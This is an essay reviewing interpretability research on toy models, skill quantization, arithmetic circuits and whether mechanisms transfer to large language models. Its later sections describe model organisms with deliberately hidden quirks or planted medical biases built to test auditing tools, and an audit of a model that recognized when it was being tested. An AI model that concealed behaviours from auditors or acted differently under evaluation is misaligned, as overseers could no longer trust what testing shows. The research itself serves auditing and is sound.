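The theorem is useful for measurement but gives no information about mechanisms. It holds even for an untrained network, because it follows from a sentence's probability being a product of word-by-word probabilities. A network could use the same weights for every subgrammar and its loss would still divide by subgrammar. The theorem also can't divide the loss between Vaintrob's two spelling rules, because each applies to the whole string and so isn't a subgrammar in this sense.

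### Learning everything at once

Schulz and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on such grammars and tracked the excess loss on each subgrammar. In one grammar, every sentence contained an arithmetic expression, a nested string like "aacbb" and a run of x's. In another, every sentence contained just one of the three. The networks improved on all the subgrammars in parallel, rather than mastering the simple ones first, as children do.

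Parallel learning is not inevitable. Schulz and colleagues proved that it happens if a training step that improves one subgrammar never harms another. They suspect that their networks meet this condition because the networks have more than enough weights for such tiny grammars, but they did not test this. They also note that Cagnetta and Wyart, who used grammars without recursion and networks that predicted only the last word, found that learning happened in distinct stages.

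So researchers can measure levels separately even if a network learns them in parallel. Vaintrob advised against using early copies of a network to isolate simple mechanisms. Parallel learning is another reason to avoid this, because an early copy of one of these transformers would contain half-learned versions of every subgrammar.

However, a subgrammar is not the same as a level of complexity. Schulz and colleagues trained a network on nested brackets and tested it on unusually long strings. Its error stayed low on long, shallow strings but grew as nesting deepened, although the correct prediction was the same in every case. In this grammar, only about 1% of bracketed expressions go 20 levels deeper than the first bracket, so the failure barely affects the average loss. The network seems to have learned something that works at ordinary depths, and splitting the loss by subgrammar would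 not reveal this.

Researchers can also impose an order by training on one subgrammar first. For two-layer networks, Schulz and colleagues found that this pretraining sometimes lowered the final loss, even though the networks then spent less time on the full grammar. With a grammar resembling Python code, pretraining also made the attention layers of independently trained networks more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.249 to 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pretrained attention layers also distinguished more clearly between sentences with and without the subgrammar. The order of the training data might therefore help somewhat in designing toy models with well-separated mechanisms.

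### Many skills and no gaps

The grammars above have a handful of parts, while a language has an enormous number of facts and skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that these come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. It learns the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which text requires them follows a power law. The k-th most common quantum has frequency

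p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

The loss comes from the quanta that the network hasn't learned, just as it comes from the ignored features in weak superposition. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss is proportional to 1/n^α, so it falls as a power of network size if every quantum takes the same number of parameters. In this model, the average loss can therefore fall smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

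If the model is right, language skills are discrete but lack the gaps needed to separate them by complexity. The table shows how many times more common each skill is than the next, for two values of α that Michaud and colleagues used or measured.

| Neighbouring skills | α = 0.4 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10th and 11th | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 100th and 101st | 1.014 | 1.011 |

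If all skills take the same number of bits, these are also the ratios of cases covered per bit. After the first few skills, each one then covers nearly as many cases per bit as the one before it, whereas the last rule and the memorized nouns in the invented French program differed by a factor of 84. Gaps could reappear if the skills fell into groups with very different bit counts. If bit counts varied from skill to skill without forming such groups, they would more likely blur the ranking than create a gap.

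Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input is a label naming a subtask, followed by 100 bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at three positions assigned to that subtask. The loss on each subtask fell suddenly, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. As with the subgrammars, the labels let a researcher measure each subtask separately even though there are no gaps between them.

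Ordinary text has no such labels. In the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some words dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but the loss on most words fell at several sizes. They interpret the second pattern as several quanta contributing to one prediction. It could equally mean that the underlying improvement is gradual, and they say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

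Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta directly, by grouping words on which the smallest Pythia model's loss had similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model's scaling implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two exponents are compatible. But this is weak support, because −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, nearly three times the 0.083 they obtained from the loss.

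Their Pythia measurements also complicate Vaintrob's suggestion to use average loss to set a level of precision. Most of the average came from words with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, although losses near zero were by far the most common. Two networks with the same average loss could therefore differ considerably in the rules they apply to easy words.

### Evidence since 2023

Later studies support the idea that smooth averages hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to find such changes without labels. For each example, the method divides the change in loss among directions of movement in the weights. The share for one direction is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it. The method then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times in the same direction.

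In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of each digit. Dividing the loss by direction also recovered carrying. The tens digit of 457 + 268 requires both skills, so a single loss curve mixes them. This is good evidence that researchers can separate some skills that share examples, which they can't do with the subgrammar theorem.

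A mechanism can develop gradually even when performance improves suddenly, though. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build internal features before abruptly mastering the task. Todd and colleagues found that the in-context algebra network's loss dropped sharply when it learned to copy facts word for word, and again when it learned to copy them with the letters reversed, but later mechanisms emerged more gradually.

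Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revised the theory to let one skill depend on another. They derive a learning time of approximately

time to learn ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand is the share of examples that require the skill. Conditional complexity is the difficulty of learning the skill given what the network can already do. For instance, computing the eighth power of a number is much easier for a network that can already square. The inverse of the formula resembles Vaintrob's rating of circuits by importance divided by complexity, although complexity here concerns the path of training rather than a length in bits.

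According to this formula, the order of learning is a poor guide to complexity. A skill of complexity 5 that 10% of examples require takes as long to learn as a skill of complexity 1 that 2% require. Minniti and colleagues also changed the order of learning by changing the data. In their artificial task, dependent problems build on the answers to basic ones. The network learned the basic problems first when the dependent problems were 1.1 times as common, but mostly learned the dependent problems first, apparently by a direct shortcut, when they were five times as common.

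Minniti and colleagues then studied a three-layer transformer that turns numerals into English words, trained on 300 numbers. From its training history they recovered 13 candidate skills, three of which appeared almost immediately and the rest in separate bands. A simplified model built from these skills chose the same word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. The bands suggest that gaps can exist when a task has few skills. But number names follow a compact procedure, and they have not tried the method on natural language or on large models.

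In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model became accurate on simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and on combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in three before both.

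This need not contradict the parallel learning that Schulz and colleagues observed, because losses on two tasks can fall together while accuracy reaches a fixed threshold on the easier task first. The consistency between models also depended on using the same accuracy threshold for all of them. When Emmy Liu and her coauthors instead set each model's threshold at a fraction of its best score, the correlations dropped substantially.

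According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) attributes the near-independence of skills on the parity task partly to the power law in skill frequencies. The network almost finishes learning the common skills before it makes much progress on the rarer ones, so they interfere little. A power law may therefore help to separate very common skills from very rare ones, even though it leaves no gap between skills of similar frequency.

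Dependence between skills could be a bigger obstacle than the lack of gaps. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that networks sometimes have to train on a broad range of tasks to learn a narrow one, because the narrow skill builds on others. It also finds that skills are often not confined to a set of components that a researcher could keep or remove. In such cases, neither training on one level alone nor cutting out the others would isolate the mechanism.

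### Choosing the structure in advance

Real text mixes many kinds of structure, so some researchers build artificial languages with only one kind. Adam Shai and colleagues did this in 2024 with sources that have a few hidden states. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 has seen either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next symbol is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also 1, it must be the random bit, and a 0 must follow.

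These probabilities over hidden states form a belief state, which contains all the information past symbols give about future ones. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible strings produce a pattern of points. For some sources the pattern is a fractal, with copies of the whole at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, and found that a linear map from the activations to the triangle reproduced the predicted pattern. For another source, the network represented the pattern across several layers. The last layer doesn't have to distinguish belief states that give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones.

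The great advantage of this method is that researchers can work out from theory what a network should represent before they train it. They can then add a hidden state, recalculate the pattern and see whether the activations change to match. The fractal also shows that a description of very simple data may have no natural stopping point, because the pattern's finer details reflect symbols further back in the string, whose influence shrinks steadily. A source with three states has no facts or exceptions to memorize, so researchers can't use it to study how memorization interacts with tracking hidden states.

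Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* experiments cover a wider range of structures, one at a time, using standard language-model designs. To study syntax, Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial context-free grammars that produce sentences hundreds of symbols long. According to Schulz and colleagues, this analysis shows how trained transformers can carry out grammar-like computations and encode the rules in their internal states.

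To study how models learn facts, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of invented people. A model that had seen each person's facts in only one wording could memorize the text and still answer no questions about people who had no question-and-answer examples in training. To answer them, it had to be trained on rephrased or reordered versions of the same facts. Loss on the biographies would not have revealed this, since a model can reproduce a text perfectly without storing its facts in a usable form. They later estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which gives a rough limit on how much a model can memorize.

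These experiments separate syntax from facts by putting them in different datasets. This makes each easier to study, but it does not show whether the mechanisms remain separate in a network that learns both.

### Changing one property at a time

A method Liu calls interpolation is one way to find out. Its first rule, directionality, is to move steadily from simple to complex or from complex to simple. Its second, locality, is to change one feature at a time, in small steps. If researchers fully understand a toy model and the real one behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere between the two, sharply or gradually. The property they were changing at that point is the likely cause.

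Liu describes a diffusion model that showed an intriguing effect on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A student reproduced the effect with two-dimensional data and a small perceptron network, but couldn't tell whether it had the same cause, and the measure used in the toy model didn't transfer. The student had changed both the network and the data. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing the data to one typical image from each of the ten classes, then adding images a few at a time until the full dataset was restored.

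He also recommends starting with the real data and simplifying it. Another student built a simple dataset that did not behave like the real one, and making it more complex did not help. The team then realized that they could simplify the real data by adjusting one of its parameters.

An invented language illustrates how this could test for gaps between levels. Suppose the language has one grammar rule, which takes 50 bits and applies to half of all sentences. It also has 1,000 facts, which take 20 bits each, and every sentence uses one of them. The k-th fact's frequency is proportional to 1/k^s, and we vary only s, which controls how unevenly the facts occur.

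| Unevenness s | Frequency of the commonest fact | Rule's cases per bit, relative to that fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 200 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 12 times |
| 1 | 13.4% | 1.5 times |

At s = 0, a wide range of tempering temperatures should remove all the facts and leave the rule. At s = 1, the most common fact is almost as valuable per bit as the rule, and this range nearly disappears. The grammar, the number of facts and their length in bits are the same at every value of s. A researcher could train networks at several values of s to find where the rule can no longer be separated from the facts. Natural language is probably closer to s = 1, since word frequencies fall roughly as 1/k.

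Interpolation can miss effects when properties interact. Adding uneven frequencies might have no effect in a language without facts, and adding facts might have none if they are all equally common. A researcher who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing one property at a time therefore works best if the researcher keeps each change when making the next, and repeats the most important changes in a different order.

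### Simplifying the network instead

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers simplified the network but kept realistic data, so their work belongs with the toy models that use complex data. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing the great majority of weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several small tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could reach a chosen loss with the activity of everything else fixed at its average.

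In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one network, an early neuron detected quotation marks of either kind and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the text. Across the tasks studied, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense networks with a similar overall loss.

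Fixing the loss before looking for the circuit is close to what Vaintrob asks researchers to do. But the method separates mechanisms by task, and the circuit for a single task could still contain both a rule and its exceptions. Repeating the search at several target losses would trace a precision-complexity trade-off, with complexity measured in connections instead of bits. If the rule and its exceptions were far apart in complexity, the circuit should stay the same size over a wide range of targets and then grow quickly as the target loss was lowered further.

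Sparse networks need far more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To study existing dense models, they trained sparse networks alongside them with "bridges" that translate the activations of one network into those of the other at each layer. A researcher can change an understandable feature in the sparse network, such as the type of quotation mark, translate the change across the bridge and see whether the dense model's output changes as expected. In early tests on a few tasks, this worked to some extent. A successful translation shows that the dense model responds to the feature, but it may compute the feature through other connections or use mechanisms that the sparse network lacks.

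## Do mechanisms found in toy models hold in large models?

Bridges between sparse and dense networks test for transfer, which means that a mechanism found in a simplified model also operates in a realistic one. Transfer can fail because the large model lacks the mechanism, or because it produces the same behaviour in another way. In the second case, the matching behaviour can be mistaken for evidence of transfer. Researchers can rule out these failures only by examining the large model. Neel Nanda describes some who write detailed proposals about elegant toy models without any step for checking that real language models work the same way, which he considers a crucial mistake.

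### Peas and mice

A 2026 defence of toy models compares them to the peas and mice used in biology. Gregor Mendel chose peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results, and the regularities he found applied well beyond peas. Judah Folkman cured cancer in mice with drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels, but when asked about human patients, he said only that he could probably help mice. The paper argues that researchers can use small networks to learn what a full explanation looks like, then ask which parts of it hold in larger ones.

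The comparison with mice supports Nanda's demand as much as it counters it, because many drugs that work in mice fail in people, which is why medicine runs human trials. Biologists also know that mice resemble people because the two share ancestors and most of their genes. There is less reason to expect toy transformers to resemble large ones, since they usually learn from different data, which may favour different mechanisms. The defence is stronger on timing, because a reviewer who rejects every result that lacks proof in a large language model would, by the same standard, have rejected Folkman's results in mice.

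### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the clearest case of a mechanism that researchers found in a tiny model and then looked for in bigger ones. In 2021, Elhage and other Anthropic researchers studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalska" and later reaches "Marta" again. A head in the first layer has already copied information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Kowalska" holds the information that "Marta" came before it. At the second "Marta", a head in the second layer, called the induction head, attends to that position and raises the logit of "Kowalska". The induction head needs the first head's output, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do this.

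In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap widened abruptly early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump, but it appeared when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In small models, they switched off heads one at a time and confirmed that induction heads contributed to in-context learning. They didn't do this in the large models, so their evidence there was only correlational.

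Large models do contain induction heads, which look back to what followed an earlier copy of the current token. It is less clear how much in-context learning these heads explain. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with heads that encode which task a series of examples demonstrates. Across 12 language models, the ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the task-encoding heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had started training as induction heads. The two studies measured in-context learning differently, so induction heads may still explain much of the fall in loss over the course of a text. But someone extrapolating from the two-layer model would have correctly predicted that large models contain induction heads and misjudged how much they contribute to in-context learning.

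### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The toy model of superposition mainly gave researchers a reason to build a tool. In superposition, individual neurons mix several features, so Anthropic researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them. In 2023 they applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of which responded to one recognizable thing, such as Arabic script. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

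These results fit the part of the toy model in which features are directions that are rarely active and outnumber the dimensions. They don't show that features form pentagons or pairs. The fit also calls for some caution, because researchers train an autoencoder to produce a dictionary of rarely active directions, and it will do so whether or not the network uses them. The bridge experiment is better evidence because it changed what the model wrote.

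Later results were mixed. Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Lee Sharkey, best known for early work on the method, told Daniel Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he and his colleagues had noticed conceptual and practical problems with it. They decided to break up a network's weights instead of its activations.

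The toy model's success was therefore a poor guide to how well autoencoders would work on language models. This does not refute superposition, because a language model could store its features just as the toy model does while an autoencoder recovers them badly.

### How language models add

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison, because researchers knew from modular addition what to look for. Ordinary sums don't wrap round, so a language model can't rely on circles alone. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the multilayer perceptrons mainly estimate the size of the answer, using waves with long periods, while the attention layers mainly do modular addition with short periods, for example to work out whether the answer is odd or even.

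*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) add two numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number by its position on several circles and along a line, so counting upwards traces a helix. They argue that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, using a form of Nanda and colleagues' clock algorithm.

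The sum 36 + 59 shows how the circles and the line could work together. On a circle where ten steps make a full turn, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add up to 1.5 turns, the same position as half a turn, so the answer ends in 5. The possible answers are then 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, and an estimate that the answer is in the nineties picks out 95.

There is causal evidence that the models use the helix to add, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't establish exactly how the perceptrons turn two helices into one. The clock and pizza accounts of the toy network differ on this same step. The periodic representation and the general idea of adding angles therefore carry over to the language models, but the detailed mechanism is as uncertain there as in the toy network.

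In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, using a method that replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with more interpretable components. One path estimated the size of the answer and another found the last digit. The second path used features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is more like looking up an answer in an addition table than turning a dial. The same features were active when the model had to add without being asked to, such as when working out a journal's year of publication from the volume number.

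Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so this part of the toy task appears inside the larger one. It is less clear whether the larger model also uses the toy mechanism. A tool that describes activations as separate features will split a circle into pieces, and each piece may look like an entry in a lookup table. The table and the circle could be two descriptions of the same computation, or Haiku could compute the digit differently from the smaller models.

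Large models must also handle digits and carrying, which addition modulo 113 does not involve. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number such as 347 as a single token. Wen and colleagues attribute errors in long sums to noise that pushes a hidden carry signal over the boundary between digits, so answers are often off by one. A researcher could not have predicted these errors from the toy network.

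Llama and the toy network both get modular sums right, but they use different methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses its machinery for ordinary addition even for months and hours, which wrap round, rather than counting months on a circle with twelve positions, as one would expect from the toy network. Probes trained only on addition also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in cyclic tasks, and changing the activations on those circles steered the answers towards a chosen number. To find the month six months after August, Llama would thus compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 into February.

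*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in functional structure. In models that learn addition from scratch, whether the periodic structure appears depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into units. Toy models of modular addition give every number its own symbol, which fixes how numbers are tokenized before training begins. Interpolation towards a language model should therefore include a step that changes only the tokenizer.

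### Compressed computation

Researchers can also misread the toy model itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for breaking up weights on a small network that was meant to have a known solution. The network was trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero. A residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons to the output, supplied the xᵢ, leaving only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs.

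One obvious solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored ReLU causes no error when its input is negative and an error of x when it is positive, so its average squared error is

½ × ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6, or about 0.167

Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is half of this, about 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all the features alike. It seemed to be computing in superposition, which Hänni and colleagues had shown to be possible in theory.

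Computation in superposition relies on sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network relied on sparsity less than it should, so they gave the phenomenon a separate name, compressed computation. Sharkey, a coauthor, told Filan in June 2025 that further experiments on this point were still somewhat inconclusive.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first posted later that month, traced the low loss to the residual connection. The original network stored its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Such directions overlap slightly, which is enough for each input to leak into every other output. The neurons had to correct the leak as well as compute the ReLUs, so their real task was to produce

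ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

A rough calculation suggests why the extra work could lower the loss. Without M, the neurons have to pass on positive inputs at full strength in all 100 independent directions, and neglecting any 50 of them raises the loss by the same amount. With M, the required strength ranges from about 0.3 in some directions to 1.5 in others, so the network can use its 50 neurons for the strongest directions and neglecting the rest adds relatively little to the loss. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights did lie mostly in these 50 directions.

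They tested their explanation by changing M. With M set to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs was no lower than 0.083. The loss fell as they increased M, until M became too large. A matrix of random numbers worked too, so the effect didn't depend on the original embedding. The leak might still have only helped training find a solution that would also work without it, so they trained a network with the leak and then continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately went back up to the level of the obvious solution.

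The "probably" in the paper's title is fair, because some of the mechanism is still unexplained. A network built by hand from M alone achieved a loss below 0.083 and followed a similar pattern as M grew, but its loss remained higher than the trained network's.

The original mistake was to use a baseline loss of 0.083, which the obvious solution achieves on the clean task, when the network was solving a different task. Braun and colleagues had also evaluated each network only at the level of sparsity used in its training, which hid how much the solution depended on sparsity. Task design can add to the confusion. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks that compute ANDs, notes that when the hidden layer is smaller than the input, researchers can't easily tell compressed computation from computation in superposition.

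Such a mistake can spread to other research. Braun and colleagues had built the network to provide a known answer and expected a good method to find 100 components, one for each ReLU. If the network doesn't compute 100 ReLUs, a method that finds 100 components may be worse than one that doesn't.

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the task to work after all in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim also coauthored the original paper and the reinterpretation.) They removed the residual connection, which also removed the leak, and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of the square, because the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on 50 of 100 features and none on the others, while another has an error of 0.7 on all 100. Their summed squares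 are almost equal, at 50 and 49, but their summed fourth powers are 50 and 24.

With squared error, the network ignored half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the obvious solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve such sets. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons switched the output to the other feature every time. Replacing the weights with a simplified version, which has three adjustable numbers once the sets are fixed, raised the loss by only 13%.

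The solution resembles the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues had proposed, so training can find something like them. This doesn't show that language models compute this way. The mechanism appeared with one exponent in the loss but not with the other, and language models train on a different loss, based on the logarithm of a probability. They also have many layers, whereas this network has one.

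### Larger test cases

Model organisms do not fully avoid these problems, even though each one is a fine-tuned version of a real language model. Researchers often use them to check whether interpretability tools can uncover a hidden behaviour, but the results depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms by training harmless quirks into two language models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The three quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Their paper, *The Model Organism Lottery*, compares seven training methods for each quirk. Six used example conversations, documents that worked the quirk into their text, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers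 (direct preference optimization, or DPO), with each kind of data used both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material. The seventh repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk built into the data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

A quirk is easier to detect when the model shows it more often, so they adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and sometimes with the base model. The version with the more realistic training was usually among the hardest to interpret. Changing the order of the training data made little difference,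 at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation between methods.

The team also trained 96 models to imitate either model organisms or models instructed to show a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the models that imitated them, possibly because the imitators learned from ordinary-looking answers rather than specially written data with an unnatural style. Earlier work had suggested mixing in unrelated material to make quirks harder to find, but this had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and barely changed in four.

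In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace measure the side effects of training model organisms by comparing each one with its base model on general knowledge, conversation, and the naturalness of its reasoning and activations. They sampled 80 organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. On average, these scored 86% of the base model's level in conversation and 47% in the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

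Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. DPO again did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. The best results came from moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × trained weights

In one organism, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or less. Accuracy on general medical questions recovered as q decreased.

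Findings seem to conflict on whether realism makes a hidden behaviour harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training usually hid it better. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens, which translates activations into words, to 19 of the same organisms. It revealed more in organisms that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among Wang and colleagues' own organisms, it revealed more about the racial bias in those with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in those that were better at conversation. These results are only correlations, and the two studies also treated realism differently. Szablewski and colleagues varied how the behaviour was trained into the model, while Wang and colleagues measured how well the model kept its original abilities.

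Sparse autoencoders also gave inconsistent results. They gave Szablewski and colleagues little valid signal, but they helped Wang and colleagues' automated auditor identify the racial bias. A researcher who tested them on only one of these sets of models would have confidently concluded that they were helpful or unhelpful, depending on the set.

Using a real language model doesn't guarantee a representative test. All these organisms inherited their mechanisms from ordinary training, but choices made in a short final stage still changed how well a tool appeared to work. The designer of a toy model also chooses the data, architecture and loss, which is even more reason to vary them before drawing conclusions about a tool.

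### Can a terabyte have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott raise an objection that would apply even if every mechanism found in toy models held in large ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing each molecule. They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to monitor and control a model.

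In a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests that other parts of the model also contributed.

The argument from size is weaker for single mechanisms than for whole models. The modular addition network has far more weights than its algorithm needs, yet a short description accounts for nearly all its answers. Much of a language model's size may go into storing facts, which no explanation could compress very far, but researchers rarely need to explain each fact. If only the general mechanisms are compact, that is a good reason to study them separately from the facts.

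It is harder to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that a compressed explanation loses the unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. Degrading a network to isolate its simple mechanisms deliberately removes these cases. A partial remedy is to remove the simple mechanism instead, as Nanda and colleagues did to measure excluded loss. Researchers who could subtract a simple mechanism from a language model could then search what remains for exceptions. But this requires a precise account of the mechanism, and no existing account of addition in language models is precise enough yet.

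### Starting from the large model

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, described an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks in near-complete detail. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for the safety of real models and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. They try the simplest method first, such as asking the model or training a linear probe, and use more elaborate tools only if these do better.

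One of the team's examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that sometimes recognized when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse. They could not have done this study on a two-layer transformer, because it would have no concept of a test. Working on large models also lets researchers find out if a method fails on the task that matters before they have spent years perfecting it on arithmetic.

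The approach can also mislead, because a stand-in task may not be representative. Such tasks often come from model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing an organism with the model they made it from, but an auditor of a leading model often has no earlier version without the suspicious behaviour. Success on the large model's task also doesn't show why a method works, so it is hard to predict when the method will fail.

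*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Toy models could help with the first two steps. They have already supplied descriptions to test. Researchers looked for circles in language models partly because small networks had used them, and the search was worthwhile even where the models turned out to use the circles differently. A toy model can also provide a known answer for checking methods that break a network into parts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network for this, now that they understand most of its solution.

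Small models also need so little compute that researchers can train them from scratch many times. Szablewski and colleagues could add their quirks at only one late stage of OLMo's training, and they expect behaviours that enter earlier to be harder to detect. To test this, a researcher could train several small language models and introduce the same quirk at a different point in each, keeping it equally frequent in the finished models. If the tools did worse on quirks that entered earlier, the researcher could use a few runs on a larger model to check whether the pattern holds there.
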